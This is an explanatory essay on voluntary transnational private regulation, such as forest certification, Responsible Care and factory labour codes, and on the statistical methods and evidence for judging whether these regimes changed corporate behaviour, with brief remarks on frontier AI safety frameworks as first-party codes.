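# Transnational private regulation: when voluntary global rules change corporate behaviour, and what this implies for AI safety frameworks

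## What is transnational private regulation, and why do companies accept it?

Transnational private regulation means rules about business conduct across borders that companies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) or other non-state bodies make, monitor or enforce. Examples include schemes that label timber from certified forests and the code of conduct that a clothing brand imposes on a factory in Vietnam. No law obliges companies to take part, but many do. In *The Private Regulation of Global Corporate Conduct*, the political scientist David Vogel (2006) put the number of industry and product codes at more than 250, nearly all of them about labour or the environment.

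Private rule-making is old. In *Transnational Private Regulation*, a guide to the research, Verbruggen and Paiement (2017) suggest that its earliest form was arguably the medieval law merchant, the customs by which traders governed their own dealings. Most private rules since then have also served traders. A common screw thread or a shared grade of cotton, for example, makes buying and selling cheaper. The newer regimes instead mostly protect people outside the transaction, such as villagers near a logging site.

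### Treaties, laws and company policies

Transnational private regulation applies to companies directly, usually through a contract, whereas a treaty binds states, which must then make their own companies comply. The legal scholar Colin Scott, in *Non-Judicial Enforcement of Transnational Private Regulation*, points out that this makes its reach both narrower and wider than that of national law. A contract can easily apply across borders, where a statute largely can't, but it covers only those who sign it rather than everyone in a territory. A company that breaks a private rule risks losing customers and reputation rather than being fined. Private rule-makers also work without a parliament or reviewing court behind them, which is why Verbruggen and Paiement write of a legitimacy deficit.

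Private standards that are formally voluntary can be compulsory in practice. If every large supermarket demands the same private food standard, a small vegetable grower can refuse it only by giving up the business. Scott argues that membership in such cases is a condition of being in the market at all.

The line between a regime and a single firm's policy is harder to draw. In *Rules without Rights*, the sociologist Tim Bartley reserves "private regulation" for rules that organisations impose on others, typically suppliers or clients, and treats companies' joint norms for their own behaviour as self-regulation. In *Regulation and Economic Globalization*, Mayer and Gereffi sort codes by who sets or monitors them. In a first-party code, a firm proclaims and monitors its own rules, as the jeans maker Levi Strauss did in 1991. They note that such codes had little credibility with outsiders. A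 trade association writes a second-party code for its members; the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the usual example. Under third-party certification, an outside group monitors compliance.

### Six precedents and a new case

Frontier AI safety frameworks began as first-party codes. In each, a developer of the most capable AI models states how it will test for severe risks and what it will do at given danger levels. Six regimes in other industries have existed long enough to provide some evidence on whether such promises change what a company does.

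Many later labels copied the model of forest certification. Its best-known body, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), dates from 1993. It sets standards for managing forests and approves the organisations that check whether forests meet them. Brands and retailers set labour codes for their supplier factories, covering matters such as child labour, overtime and safety. Banks that adopt the Equator Principles commit to applying environmental and social conditions to the large projects they finance, such as dams and mines.

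The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit body that coordinates the internet's naming system. It uses contracts to govern the companies that run and sell domain names, and a company that loses its contract can no longer do that business.

Two of the six regimes are only partly private. The Kimberley Process, which South Africa launched in 2000, certifies that rough diamonds did not come from conflict zones. Industry and NGOs take part, but governments issue the certificates and use national law to keep uncertified stones out. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay, usually for a fee paid by the borrower. Financial regulators then wrote these ratings into their own rules, such as those on how much capital a bank must hold. If either regime worked, state involvement may be part of the reason.

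### Four tasks

Scott divides the work of any regulatory regime into setting norms, detecting departures from them, and correcting the behaviour. A voluntary regime must also recruit members, because its rules bind only those who join.

Almost anyone can write a private rule. Foresters, scientists and firms negotiated for several years before the FSC opened. Brands often draft labour codes alone, though many private standards borrow their text from intergovernmental bodies such as the International Labour Organization (ILO). Certification programmes often set standards considerably stricter than the state's, according to *Multi-Interest Self-Governance through Global Product Certification Programs* (2006). But a strict standard encourages competing schemes, and Vogel counts more than forty industry-dominated forest schemes created in response to the FSC, most of them less stringent.

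Recruitment usually starts with the largest buyers. Bartley quotes an official of the conservation group WWF who estimated that 300 to 500 companies control at least 70 per cent of the trade in the most significant commodities. If those companies are persuaded, the reasoning goes, their suppliers will follow. When the American chains Home Depot and Lowe's recognised the FSC's standards in the 1990s, their major suppliers adopted them. Governments also recruit companies. The Clinton administration convened the companies, unions and NGOs whose talks led to the Fair Labor Association, which audits factories for clothing and footwear brands.

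Checking is the most technical job and has its own vocabulary. An audit is an inspection of a site and its records against the standard. It is a third-party audit if the inspector is neither the company nor its customer, although the company may well pay for it. Certification is the checking body's statement that a product, site or company meets the standard. To have a forest certified, the owner engages an approved certification body, whose auditors visit the land and review the documents. If they are satisfied, the body issues a certificate. To sell a table as certified, someone must also show that its wood came from that forest, so each firm that handles the timber keeps records linking what it bought to what it sold. This trail of records is called the chain of custody. In 2006 about 4,500 companies and sites held FSC chain-of-custody certificates, up from 268 in 1998.

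Either half can fail. Kimberley certificates accompany bags of diamonds, not individual stones, and Vogel reports that traders mixed conflict diamonds from Ivory Coast with certified ones. Bartley reports that at Yue Yuen, the world's largest maker of athletic shoes, managers in south China at first responded to audits by falsifying records and coaching workers on what to tell the inspectors. Under continued scrutiny, the company made reforms such as replacing toxic glues, and it won praise for going beyond what the law required. Then in 2014 more than 40,000 of its workers went on strike after discovering that it had not been paying its legally required social insurance contributions, a breach the audits had not corrected.

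Penalties range from a quiet warning to expulsion. Certifiers can suspend a certificate, as the Rainforest Alliance, an American NGO, did in 2001 to Indonesia's state forestry company after violent clashes between its armed guards and Javanese villagers. Diamond traders can shame each other. A dealer who ignores an arbitration ruling may find the ruling and his photograph on the walls of diamond exchanges around the world. States can shut a market, as the Kimberley Process in effect did in 2004 when it expelled Congo-Brazzaville, which was exporting a hundred times as many diamonds as it mined. Scott argues that the effect of these penalties depends on how much members need their membership. He expects a regime to be lenient when it depends on its members more than they depend on it.

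An AI safety framework covers only the company that writes it. That company runs or commissions the tests and, unless a law or contract applies, decides what happens after a breach.

### Why such regimes spread in the 1990s

Forestry is the clearest example of how governments' failure to agree pushed reformers towards private rules. Environmental groups first asked an intergovernmental body, the International Tropical Timber Organization, to set up a certification and labelling system. It refused, largely because developing countries objected. The groups then pressed for a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, but developing countries wanted more aid to pay for setting forests aside, and rich countries resisted. Governments compromised on a statement that was not legally binding, the United Nations' *Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles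 for a Global Consensus* (1992). Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, link this failure directly to the decision of leading environmental groups to promote certification. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) opened in 1993, with WWF among its founders.

Trade law also encouraged private regulation. In *Certified Globalization*, Bartley (2004) recounts how Austria's parliament passed a law in 1992 restricting imports of tropical timber unless it came from forests that met certain conditions. The law conflicted with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which forbids discriminatory barriers, and Austria rescinded it. The government then gave roughly $1.2 million to the young FSC. The GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, bind only governments, so retailers could still require their suppliers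 to meet conditions that Austria could not impose on imports. Labour campaigners similarly turned to private codes after failing to get a "social clause" on workers' rights into the trade rules.

All of this depended on a change in how companies made things. By 2000, half of all manufacturing took place in the developing world, much of it in factories owned by independent suppliers rather than the brands they served. A firm such as Nike owned no factories, but it could tell its contractors what to do and had a reputation to protect. Mayer and Gereffi explain private regulation by two effects of this shift. Production moved beyond the reach of the states that had regulated it, leaving what they call a governance deficit, and a few large buyers gained power over suppliers.

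Bartley is less willing to explain private regulation by the need for it. In earlier work that Verbruggen and Paiement summarise, he argued that certification came out of political conflict and the compromises that ended it. Rules made this way will contain whatever the parties could accept, so they may fit the problem less well than rules designed to solve it.

Certification grew fast from a small base, but coverage stayed low. FSC certificates covered 22 million hectares in 2001 and more than 160 million in 2012, about 7.5 per cent of eligible forest. SA8000, a standard for working conditions, grew from eight certified factories in 1998 to more than 3,000 about fourteen years later, but in 2014 it covered at most about 1 per cent of workers in global production networks.

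### Why companies join

According to Vogel, companies most often accept private regulation to protect themselves from campaigns, even though he finds that few campaigns hurt their targets' sales or share prices. He explains that firms selling to consumers are highly averse to risking their brands, and that even firms with no consumer brand dislike bad press. Some executives also share their critics' concerns.

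A company's reasons for wanting a code for the whole industry, and not only for itself, are more commercial. Higher standards usually cost money, and a company that pays for them wants its competitors to pay too. One company's bad reputation can also hurt others. When some jewellers were accused of selling "blood diamonds", the whole trade suffered. Once enough firms have signed, staying out starts to look odd, and Vogel thinks this herd effect explains a good part of the later growth.

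Suppliers accept private rules mostly for market access, because their buyers insist on it. Compliance rarely brings a higher price. Fair Trade coffee growers do get one, but certified timber seldom sells for more, and many forestry firms find FSC certification too expensive for what it brings. Banks accept the rules to reduce their risk, because a loan may go bad if protesters halt the dam it financed.

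Some companies also accept private rules to forestall legislation, which is the motive critics suspect most. Vogel describes how chemical associations adopted Responsible Care partly to prevent stricter plant-safety laws after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, and how drug companies wrote an international marketing code when the World Health Organization looked ready to regulate them. But he considers such cases atypical, because companies usually faced no threat of new laws. Nike, for example, was not trying to head off regulation by Vietnam's government when it improved its factories there.

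This is persuasive about suppliers in weakly governed countries, but it has little bearing on an industry whose home government is seriously considering a statute. Bartley adds in *Transnational Corporations and Global Governance* that the same company may supply private rules while lobbying against stricter public ones, so good conduct inside a regime does not establish the regime's purpose.

A company's motive for joining also affects how much its behaviour is likely to change. A company that wants the certificate mainly to end pressure from campaigners may join without changing its practices, which is called symbolic adoption. A company that already meets the standard can join at almost no cost, and its good record then makes the regime look more effective than it is (researchers call this a selection effect).

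### Three positions

One view, which Vogel holds with reservations, is that private rules improve conduct. He calls the record mixed and says civil regulation, his term for these regimes, is clearly weaker than binding law in developed countries. But he thinks this is the wrong comparison for places where no such law is available. Compared with the real alternatives, he finds the impact of private rules "roughly comparable" to that of many treaties, and greater than that of the labour and environmental regulations of many developing countries.

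Others think the regimes serve mainly as cover, a "fig leaf", a phrase Bartley attributes to critics. Vogel names Ronnie Lipschutz and James Rowe among those who doubt that markets can repair failures of government at all. Bartley's own view is close to that of these critics. After studying forests and factories in Indonesia and China, he concluded that private rules have "mostly failed" to produce meaningful sustainability or fairness, but he also insists that they are more than empty ceremony.

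Mayer and Gereffi take the third position, that private rules work only under certain conditions. They expect private governance to flourish in "only a limited set of circumstances", mainly where powerful buyers with vulnerable brands face organised pressure and the reform costs them little.

If Vogel is right, members should behave better than similar companies that stayed out, at least where the state is weak. If the regimes are cover for existing practices, certificates should multiply without conduct changing. Mayer and Gereffi's view implies that results will be concentrated in some industries and absent from others. Bartley would expect results to be concentrated by country, because he thinks how a rule fares depends heavily on the government of the place where it is applied. FSC certification grew quickly, though shakily, in authoritarian China, but hardly spread in newly democratic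 Indonesia, where the first certified forests had been.

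## How can researchers tell whether a voluntary regime changed anything?

Counting certificates shows how many companies joined a regime but not whether they behave differently, so researchers can't use it to decide between these three positions. Scheltema (2014), in *Assessing Effectiveness of International Private Regulations in the CSR Arena*, also points out that the notion of effectiveness is not specified, since a lawyer, an economist, a sociologist and a psychologist would each measure something different.

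People who say that a regime works may mean that companies joined it (adoption), that their documents satisfy the auditor (compliance on paper), that their managers and workers act differently (changed practice), or that there is less pollution, injury or forest loss than there would otherwise be (changed outcome). None of these guarantees the next. Yue Yuen's managers falsified records for the auditors, seeking compliance on paper without changed practice. A company can also change its practice with little effect on the outcome. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, required members to keep reducing "wastes and releases" but set no level. King and Lenox (2000) observe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

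### The missing comparison

Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the regime. To credit the regime, a researcher needs to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same companies or places without it, which nobody can observe. The most reliable estimate would come from an experiment that assigned membership by lottery, but Romero, Sills and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the impacts of Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification*, note that such trials are still uncommon in conservation. Companies choose whether to join, so researchers have to estimate the counterfactual from those that didn't.

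Selection effects distort any such stand-in, sometimes to the regime's disadvantage. In a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that the firms with the most trouble cutting pollution may join to learn from the others. A simple comparison would then make the regime look worse than it is. So researchers can't work out which way to correct the result just from knowing that members selected themselves. Symbolic adoption is a different problem because the regime really has failed to change the member.

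### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They show the share of forest lost per year in two groups of logging concessions (areas a company has the right to log).

| | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified concessions | 1.4% | 1.0% | −0.4 points |
| Uncertified concessions | 3.2% | 3.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gap between the groups | 1.8 points | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |

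In the "after" column, certified concessions lose 2.0 points less forest a year than uncertified ones, or two-thirds less. Most of that gap existed before anyone had a certificate, so the "after" column alone overstates the effect of certification. Perhaps the certified concessions lie further from roads, or their owners were already more careful.

Matching adjusts for measurable differences between certified and uncertified concessions. Researchers record traits that could affect both joining and forest loss, such as distance to a road, slope and past logging, as they were before certification. They then pair each certified concession with the uncertified one that most resembles it, drop those without a close match, and compare the pairs. In a common variant, propensity score matching, they use these traits to estimate how likely each concession was to join, then pair concessions with similar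 likelihoods. Matching can't adjust for traits that researchers haven't measured, such as how careful an owner is. If carefulness drives both certification and low forest loss, the pairs will still differ in it, and researchers can't attribute the difference in forest loss to certification alone.

Difference-in-differences handles some of these hidden traits by comparing changes instead of levels. Forest loss fell by 0.4 points in the certified group and by 0.2 points in the uncertified group. Certification can't explain the second fall, assuming the certificates had no influence there, so subtracting it from the first leaves an estimated effect of 0.2 points, a tenth of the naive estimate. An owner who was always careful no longer distorts the answer, because the carefulness was there both before and after certification. The method relies on what *A primer on optimal transport for causal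 inference with observational data* (2025) and most textbooks call the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before certification, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

Even the remaining 0.2 points may not be a gain for forests, because harm may have moved outside the regime instead of stopping, which is called leakage. Suppose the two groups cover equal areas, and loggers who could no longer work in certified concessions moved to uncertified ones, adding 0.1 points to the loss there. Without this leakage, the uncertified rate would have fallen by 0.3 points to 2.9%. On the same trend, the certified rate would have fallen to 1.1% without certification. Certification therefore reduced the loss by 0.1 points in certified concessions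 but raised it by 0.1 points in uncertified ones, for a net saving of zero. Difference-in-differences still gives 0.2, because it counts the extra damage in the comparison group as part of certification's benefit.

Comparisons are also harder because companies usually join a regime in different years. The standard regression then partly uses early joiners as the comparison group for late joiners. If the early joiners are still improving, the regression subtracts their improvement from that of the late joiners, which can make a real benefit look like a harm. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) re-ran 1,430 published estimates from 116 economics papers to test how often this matters. Newer methods reversed the sign in 12.0 to 14.9% of comparisons, but only 2.8 to 3.9% had both a reversed sign and a statistically significant difference between the two estimates.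 In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, Proserpio (2026) found more reversals in two business journals, 18.0 to 25.1%, but the sample was about 30 papers, so few that a single one can shift the figures. These results justify some extra doubt about older studies in which companies joined at different times, but they don't justify dismissing those studies.

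### When only a few members exist

Matching works badly with only three certified concessions, because chance differences don't average out. Synthetic control is designed for this situation. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, call it arguably the most important innovation in evaluation methods of the previous fifteen years. The researcher takes one certified concession and looks for a blend of uncertified ones, say 60% concession A and 40% concession B, whose weighted average forest loss followed the same path in the years before certification. The weights then stay fixed, and if the certified concession loses less forest than the blend after certification, the difference is the estimated effect.

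To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, the researcher repeats the procedure on concessions that never had a certificate, treating each as if it did. If these placebo tests produce gaps just as large, the original one means little. Rana and Sills (2018), in *Does Certification Change the Trajectory of Tree Cover in Working Forests*, applied the method to single concessions in Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia, and noted that some other certified concessions had no plausible blend of comparison concessions. The method needs a long record from before the change. It also needs comparison units that the policy does not affect, as the Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool* explains, and leakage violates that condition. Abadie, who helped invent the technique, warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021) that perfunctory uses of it can mislead.

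### Responsible Care

The classic test comes from the American chemical industry, partly because the government was already measuring its emissions. The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership for its roughly 180 firms. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify it. One association board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

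King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public record of emissions that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

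Firms that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. In the main model, members also improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. A second model removed any fixed differences between firms by testing whether each firm's pace changed after it joined or left. In that model, the effect of membership was no longer significant. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

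Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the selection problem by applying instrumental variables to data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. An instrument makes a firm more likely to join but affects the pollution under study in no other way. Their working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure doesn't directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. Researchers can then use the part of membership that comes from such outside pressure and ignore the part that comes from the Louisiana plant's own prospects.

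On this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of that decline. The estimate would be wrong if Dow's engineers applied what they learned in New Jersey to plants in Louisiana, because the instrument would then affect pollution other than through membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this, but such checks can't rule it out.

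Joining might make a plant dirtier because, as King and Lenox had suggested, membership works as a kind of insurance. It relieves a firm of outside pressure, and the firm then relaxes. Some later findings fit this, since they show that members benefited whether or not they polluted less. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned government inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others.

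The best evidence for Responsible Care concerns accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. Propensity score matching gave an estimate of only 0.66, a gap large enough to make the 69.3% figure hard to rely on. Still, both estimates point to fewer accidents, and even the smaller one implied savings of $180 million a year. The programme may well have made plants safer without reducing routine emissions. If so, it would be too simple to say that it failed.

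Critics had blamed the lack of outside checks, and from 2005 the association required third-party certification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. The later data are less encouraging. A draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007, and that auditors certified that a management system existed, not that emissions met any given level. The finished article (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects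 of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a difference-in-differences test on 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

This is evidence against audits that inspect procedures, but it gives little indication of what would happen if auditors measured emissions and could expel the worst plants.

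### What a null result means

A result that is not statistically significant may be compatible with a large effect as well as with zero effect. If one study estimates a change of zero, give or take 3%, and another estimates zero, give or take 30%, neither finds a significant effect, but only the first provides good evidence that any effect is small.

The second model in King and Lenox's study shows how this happens. It looked for changes in a firm's pace after the firm joined or left the programme, so firms that were members throughout contributed almost no information about the programme's effect. Membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms over the period, so the result rested on few cases. The data were also noisy. King and Lenox had to estimate plant size in earlier years partly from self-reported production figures, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that a plant whose output fell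 by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Random error of this sort tends to pull an estimate towards zero. Effects on accidents are even harder to detect, because most plants have none in a given year.

A study can also find no effect because the comparison group changed its behaviour too. The EPA (2016) notes that when firms join a programme under threat of regulation, non-members face the same threat and may cut pollution just as much. An early study of the agency's 33/50 programme for toxic emissions found that participants cut emissions more than non-participants, but later studies found little evidence of an effect.

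Something similar may have happened with Responsible Care. The chemical industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but the programme's members did not. King and Lenox suggest as one interpretation that the programme drew public attention to the firms outside it. If that is right, comparing members with non-members makes the programme look useless or harmful even though it reduced total pollution.

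The same difficulty explains why studies of one regime can reach different results without either being wrong. Romero and colleagues describe a country-level study that found less deforestation where FSC certification was common, and several site-level studies that found little or no effect. The site-level studies compare certified forests with similar uncertified ones. If certification also leads a government to enforce its forest laws on everyone, both kinds of forest benefit and the comparison shows no difference, even though the country loses less forest. Alternatively, the national pattern may be a selection effect, if countries with capable forest agencies attract certifiers but would have protected their forests anyway. Leakage within a country produces the opposite pattern, in which certified sites lose less forest but the national total does not change.

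## Did Forest Stewardship Council certification change forests and logging?

Studies of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) disagree partly because its standard covers many things. A certified company must not turn natural forest into plantations or fields. It must also log with less damage, control illegal hunting and respect the rights of workers and indigenous people. A company could easily meet some of these requirements but not others. Most researchers have tested only the effect on forest loss, because satellites record that everywhere, every year, and nobody has comparable records for wages or gorilla numbers.

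### What a certificate requires

The FSC's members vote in a general assembly with three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests. Each chamber has a northern and a southern half, to balance rich and poor countries. The standard has ten principles and 57 more detailed criteria, according to Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025), in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* The principles cover obeying the law, workers' rights, indigenous peoples' rights, community relations, benefits from the forest, environmental impacts, planning, monitoring, forests of high conservation value, and how managers carry out the work. More than two dozen countries have national versions with indicators suited to local conditions.

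When an accredited auditor, paid by the forest's owner, finds a breach, the auditor issues a corrective action request, which tells the manager what to change to get or keep the certificate (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015, *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*). The breach may be a gap in the paperwork or damage on the ground. A certificate lasts five years, with yearly inspections, and a manager who is slow to correct a breach can lose it.

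Besides its forest and chain-of-custody certificates, the FSC issues a "controlled wood" certificate, which allows manufacturers to mix certified timber with some kinds of uncertified timber. An FSC-labelled table may therefore contain wood from uncertified forests.

### The industry's rival

European forestry associations founded the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999 as a more flexible alternative to the FSC. National bodies, many of them close to the industry, write their own standards, and PEFC endorses those that meet its benchmark. This makes it easier to allow for local conditions, but a national standard may end up describing what the industry already does. Both schemes forbid illegal logging and forest conversion and use third-party audits, though the FSC has stricter rules on auditors' independence. By 2019 PEFC covered 320 million hectares in 38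 countries and the FSC just over 200 million in 84, with some forests certified under both.

The rivalry weakened the FSC's influence over producers, because a forest owner who found the FSC too demanding could now get a label elsewhere. But the rivals also had to look credible beside the FSC, and Dröge and colleagues note that the two schemes have become somewhat more alike over time.

Chile had both FSC and PEFC certification. As American retailers began asking for sustainable wood, the forestry trade association and several semi-official agencies developed a national standard called CERTFOR, which PEFC later endorsed. Both CERTFOR and the FSC prohibited owners from replacing more natural forest with plantations, but the FSC also restricted certificates for plantations that had already replaced natural forest after 1994.

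### Forest loss at certified sites

Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, tested whether the two standards also had the same results. Between 1986 and 2011, the owners in their Chilean sample converted 38% of their natural forest to plantations, mostly of pine and eucalyptus. Chile also had a third private regime, the Joint Solutions Project. Two large timber companies signed this pact with Home Depot and ten environmental groups in 2003, after campaigners advertised against Chilean wood in the *New York Times*.

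Using matching and difference-in-differences, Heilmayr and Lambin estimated that FSC certification alone reduced the rate of conversion by 0.87 (±0.37) percentage points a year, a large effect relative to the sample's average rate of 2.11% a year from 2001 to 2011. The pact reduced the rate by 0.51 points, while CERTFOR had no significant effect. They found no sign that clearing had moved to neighbouring properties.

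So two standards with nearly the same ban had quite different results. Heilmayr and Lambin suggest that collaboration explains this, since nearly all the companies that joined the FSC in its first five years in Chile had helped to write its Chilean standard. But there could also be a selection effect. Companies that work with environmental groups to write a strict rule may already have decided to stop clearing forest, and difference-in-differences can't separate the effect of certification from the effect of a decision made at the same time.

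The three regimes also saved little forest. Heilmayr and Lambin estimate the total at 3,820 hectares, while owners converted 124,000 hectares over the whole 25 years.

Indonesia provides the other well-known positive result. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared 67 villages that overlapped FSC concessions with similar villages in ordinary logging concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, between 2000 and 2008. They went a step beyond difference-in-differences by testing whether village trends changed more after certification in the FSC villages than in the others. They estimated that certification left forest cover about 5 percentage points higher.

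This evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser threshold than most researchers accept. The 67 villages belonged to just four certified concessions, so one unusually good or bad company could have shifted the result a lot. Most of the certificates dated from 2006, which left about two years for an effect to appear.

Elsewhere, researchers have mostly found little or no effect. *Impacts of certification, uncertified concessions, and protected areas on forest loss* (Panlasigui, Rico-Straffon and colleagues, 2018) compared 20 certified concessions in Cameroon with 94 uncertified ones. Between 2000 and 2013, the certified concessions lost 0.21% of their forest and the uncertified ones lost 0.44%. After matching and removing fixed differences between places, the gap was 0.02 percentage points a year and not statistically significant.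 The only significant reduction in forest loss was in the East region, at 0.03 points a year.

Panlasigui and colleagues' results rule out a large effect on the area of forest saved, as they conclude, but certification could still have prevented a large share of the forest loss. Uncertified concessions were losing only about 0.03% of their forest a year, so there was little loss to prevent. A true effect of 0.02 percentage points would mean that certification had prevented perhaps half of it, and the study couldn't distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

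Peru had a bigger problem with illegal logging. Government inspectors had visited 64% of concessions by 2013 and found irregularities in most of them. *Forest concessions and eco-certifications in the Peruvian Amazon* (Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers 525 concessions, 34 of which obtained FSC certificates between 2006 and 2013. The study used newer difference-in-differences methods, which allow for companies joining in different years, and checked for parallel trends with forest records going back to 1986. It found no significant effect of certification on forest loss. Dröge and colleagues report that an earlier paper, *Logging Concessions, Certification & Protected Areas in the Peruvian Amazon* (Rico-Straffon, Panlasigui and colleagues, 2018), found a reduction of 0.1% in one of three regions, and that Anderson and colleagues found no difference in the Peruvian Amazon in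 2019.

Blackman and colleagues studied Mexico, where most forests belong to communities. They compared 64 forest units that were certified at some point with a group drawn from 2,946 that never were. They tested for effects with different timing, including improvements that managers might have made before the first audit in order to pass it. They also ran the analysis on only the units that were certified at some point, to account for hidden differences between those that joined and those that didn't. None of these tests detected an effect on deforestation. The NGOs that introduced the FSC to Mexico initially concentrated on forests that were already well run, which may explain the result.

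Dröge and colleagues summarise two further studies. Rana and Sills, who had earlier applied synthetic control to single concessions, found in 2024 that certification made deforestation less likely in the Brazilian Amazon. Villalobos and colleagues found in 2018 that neither FSC nor PEFC certification reduced forest degradation in Sweden.

Who was clearing the forest may partly explain the pattern. In Chile, landowners were deliberately clearing it themselves, and certification required them to stop. Selective loggers in Cameroon were taking less than one tree per hectare, which is barely visible in satellite images, and in much of the tropics the people who clear forest are farmers who hold no certificate. A certificate binds only the company that holds it, so I would expect it to save forest mainly where that company would otherwise have cleared it.

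### Large mammals in Gabon and Congo

The strongest evidence for the FSC concerns animals. Logging roads let hunters into forest once too remote to reach, and hunters prefer big animals, which breed slowly. Certified companies must limit this hunting, so they close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, run patrols and supply workers with other meat. Utrecht University's *FSC-certification of tropical forests proves beneficial for gorillas and elephants* also mentions checkpoints on the main routes.

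Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, used camera traps to compare mammals in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They paired each of seven certified concessions with the nearest uncertified one that had similar terrain and forest. Within each pair, they chose areas at similar distances from roads, rivers, settlements and protected areas. They set out 28 to 36 cameras per concession on a one-kilometre grid, usually for two to three months, at the same time in both concessions in a pair. The 474 cameras took nearly 1.3 million photographs and recorded 55 mammal species.

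The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in certified concessions. The difference came from the larger animals:

| Body weight or group | Encounter rate in certified concessions, relative to uncertified ones |
|---|---|
| Under 10 kg | No difference |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times |
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| Forest elephants | 2.5 times |
| Primates | 1.8 times |
| Critically endangered species | 2.7 times |

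Field teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified concessions, while the numbers of small animals did not differ. Together, these findings suggest that hunting is the explanation. If the certified concessions had richer forest, they would probably have more mice and squirrels too.

But the cameras ran only from 2018 to 2021, so there are no data from before certification. A company that had always policed its roads would have had more elephants before it was certified, and would also have found certification easier to get. Matching on terrain and distance can't remove that difference. The seven certified concessions belonged to only five companies, and one other certified company in the region refused access.

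Elephants' ranges can span several concessions, and Zwerts and colleagues suggest that elephants may seek out certified ones because they are safer there. If so, some of the extra elephants may have come from uncertified concessions nearby, and the comparison would overstate the benefit of certification, as it does when there is leakage. Encounter rates also depend on how much animals move, not only on how many there are, though Zwerts and colleagues think movement is unlikely to explain differences this consistent.

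The funders listed in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* include the Dutch and German branches of WWF, which helped to found the FSC, and a programme that promotes certified logging. This is a smaller concern than the lack of data from before certification, because the study's data are public and the differences between FSC and non-FSC forests are large.

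Other species may benefit less. Zwerts and colleagues cite an earlier multi-site study that found no effect on the number of bird species, although birds travel so far that they may be a poor indicator of how one concession is run. Dröge and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Matias and colleagues that linked FSC certification to more mammals and more species of trees and shrubs, but often found neutral effects on biodiversity overall.

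### Forest loss in whole countries

Dröge and colleagues found that more certification was not associated with less forest loss at the national level, and that the FSC did no better than PEFC. They used yearly data from 2005 to 2019, covering 122 countries in two of their models and 113 in the third, and controlled for income, population, corruption and the economic weight of farming and forestry. In two of the models, more certification was associated with slightly more forest loss, but a 10% increase in coverage corresponded to an increase in loss of less than 0.01%.

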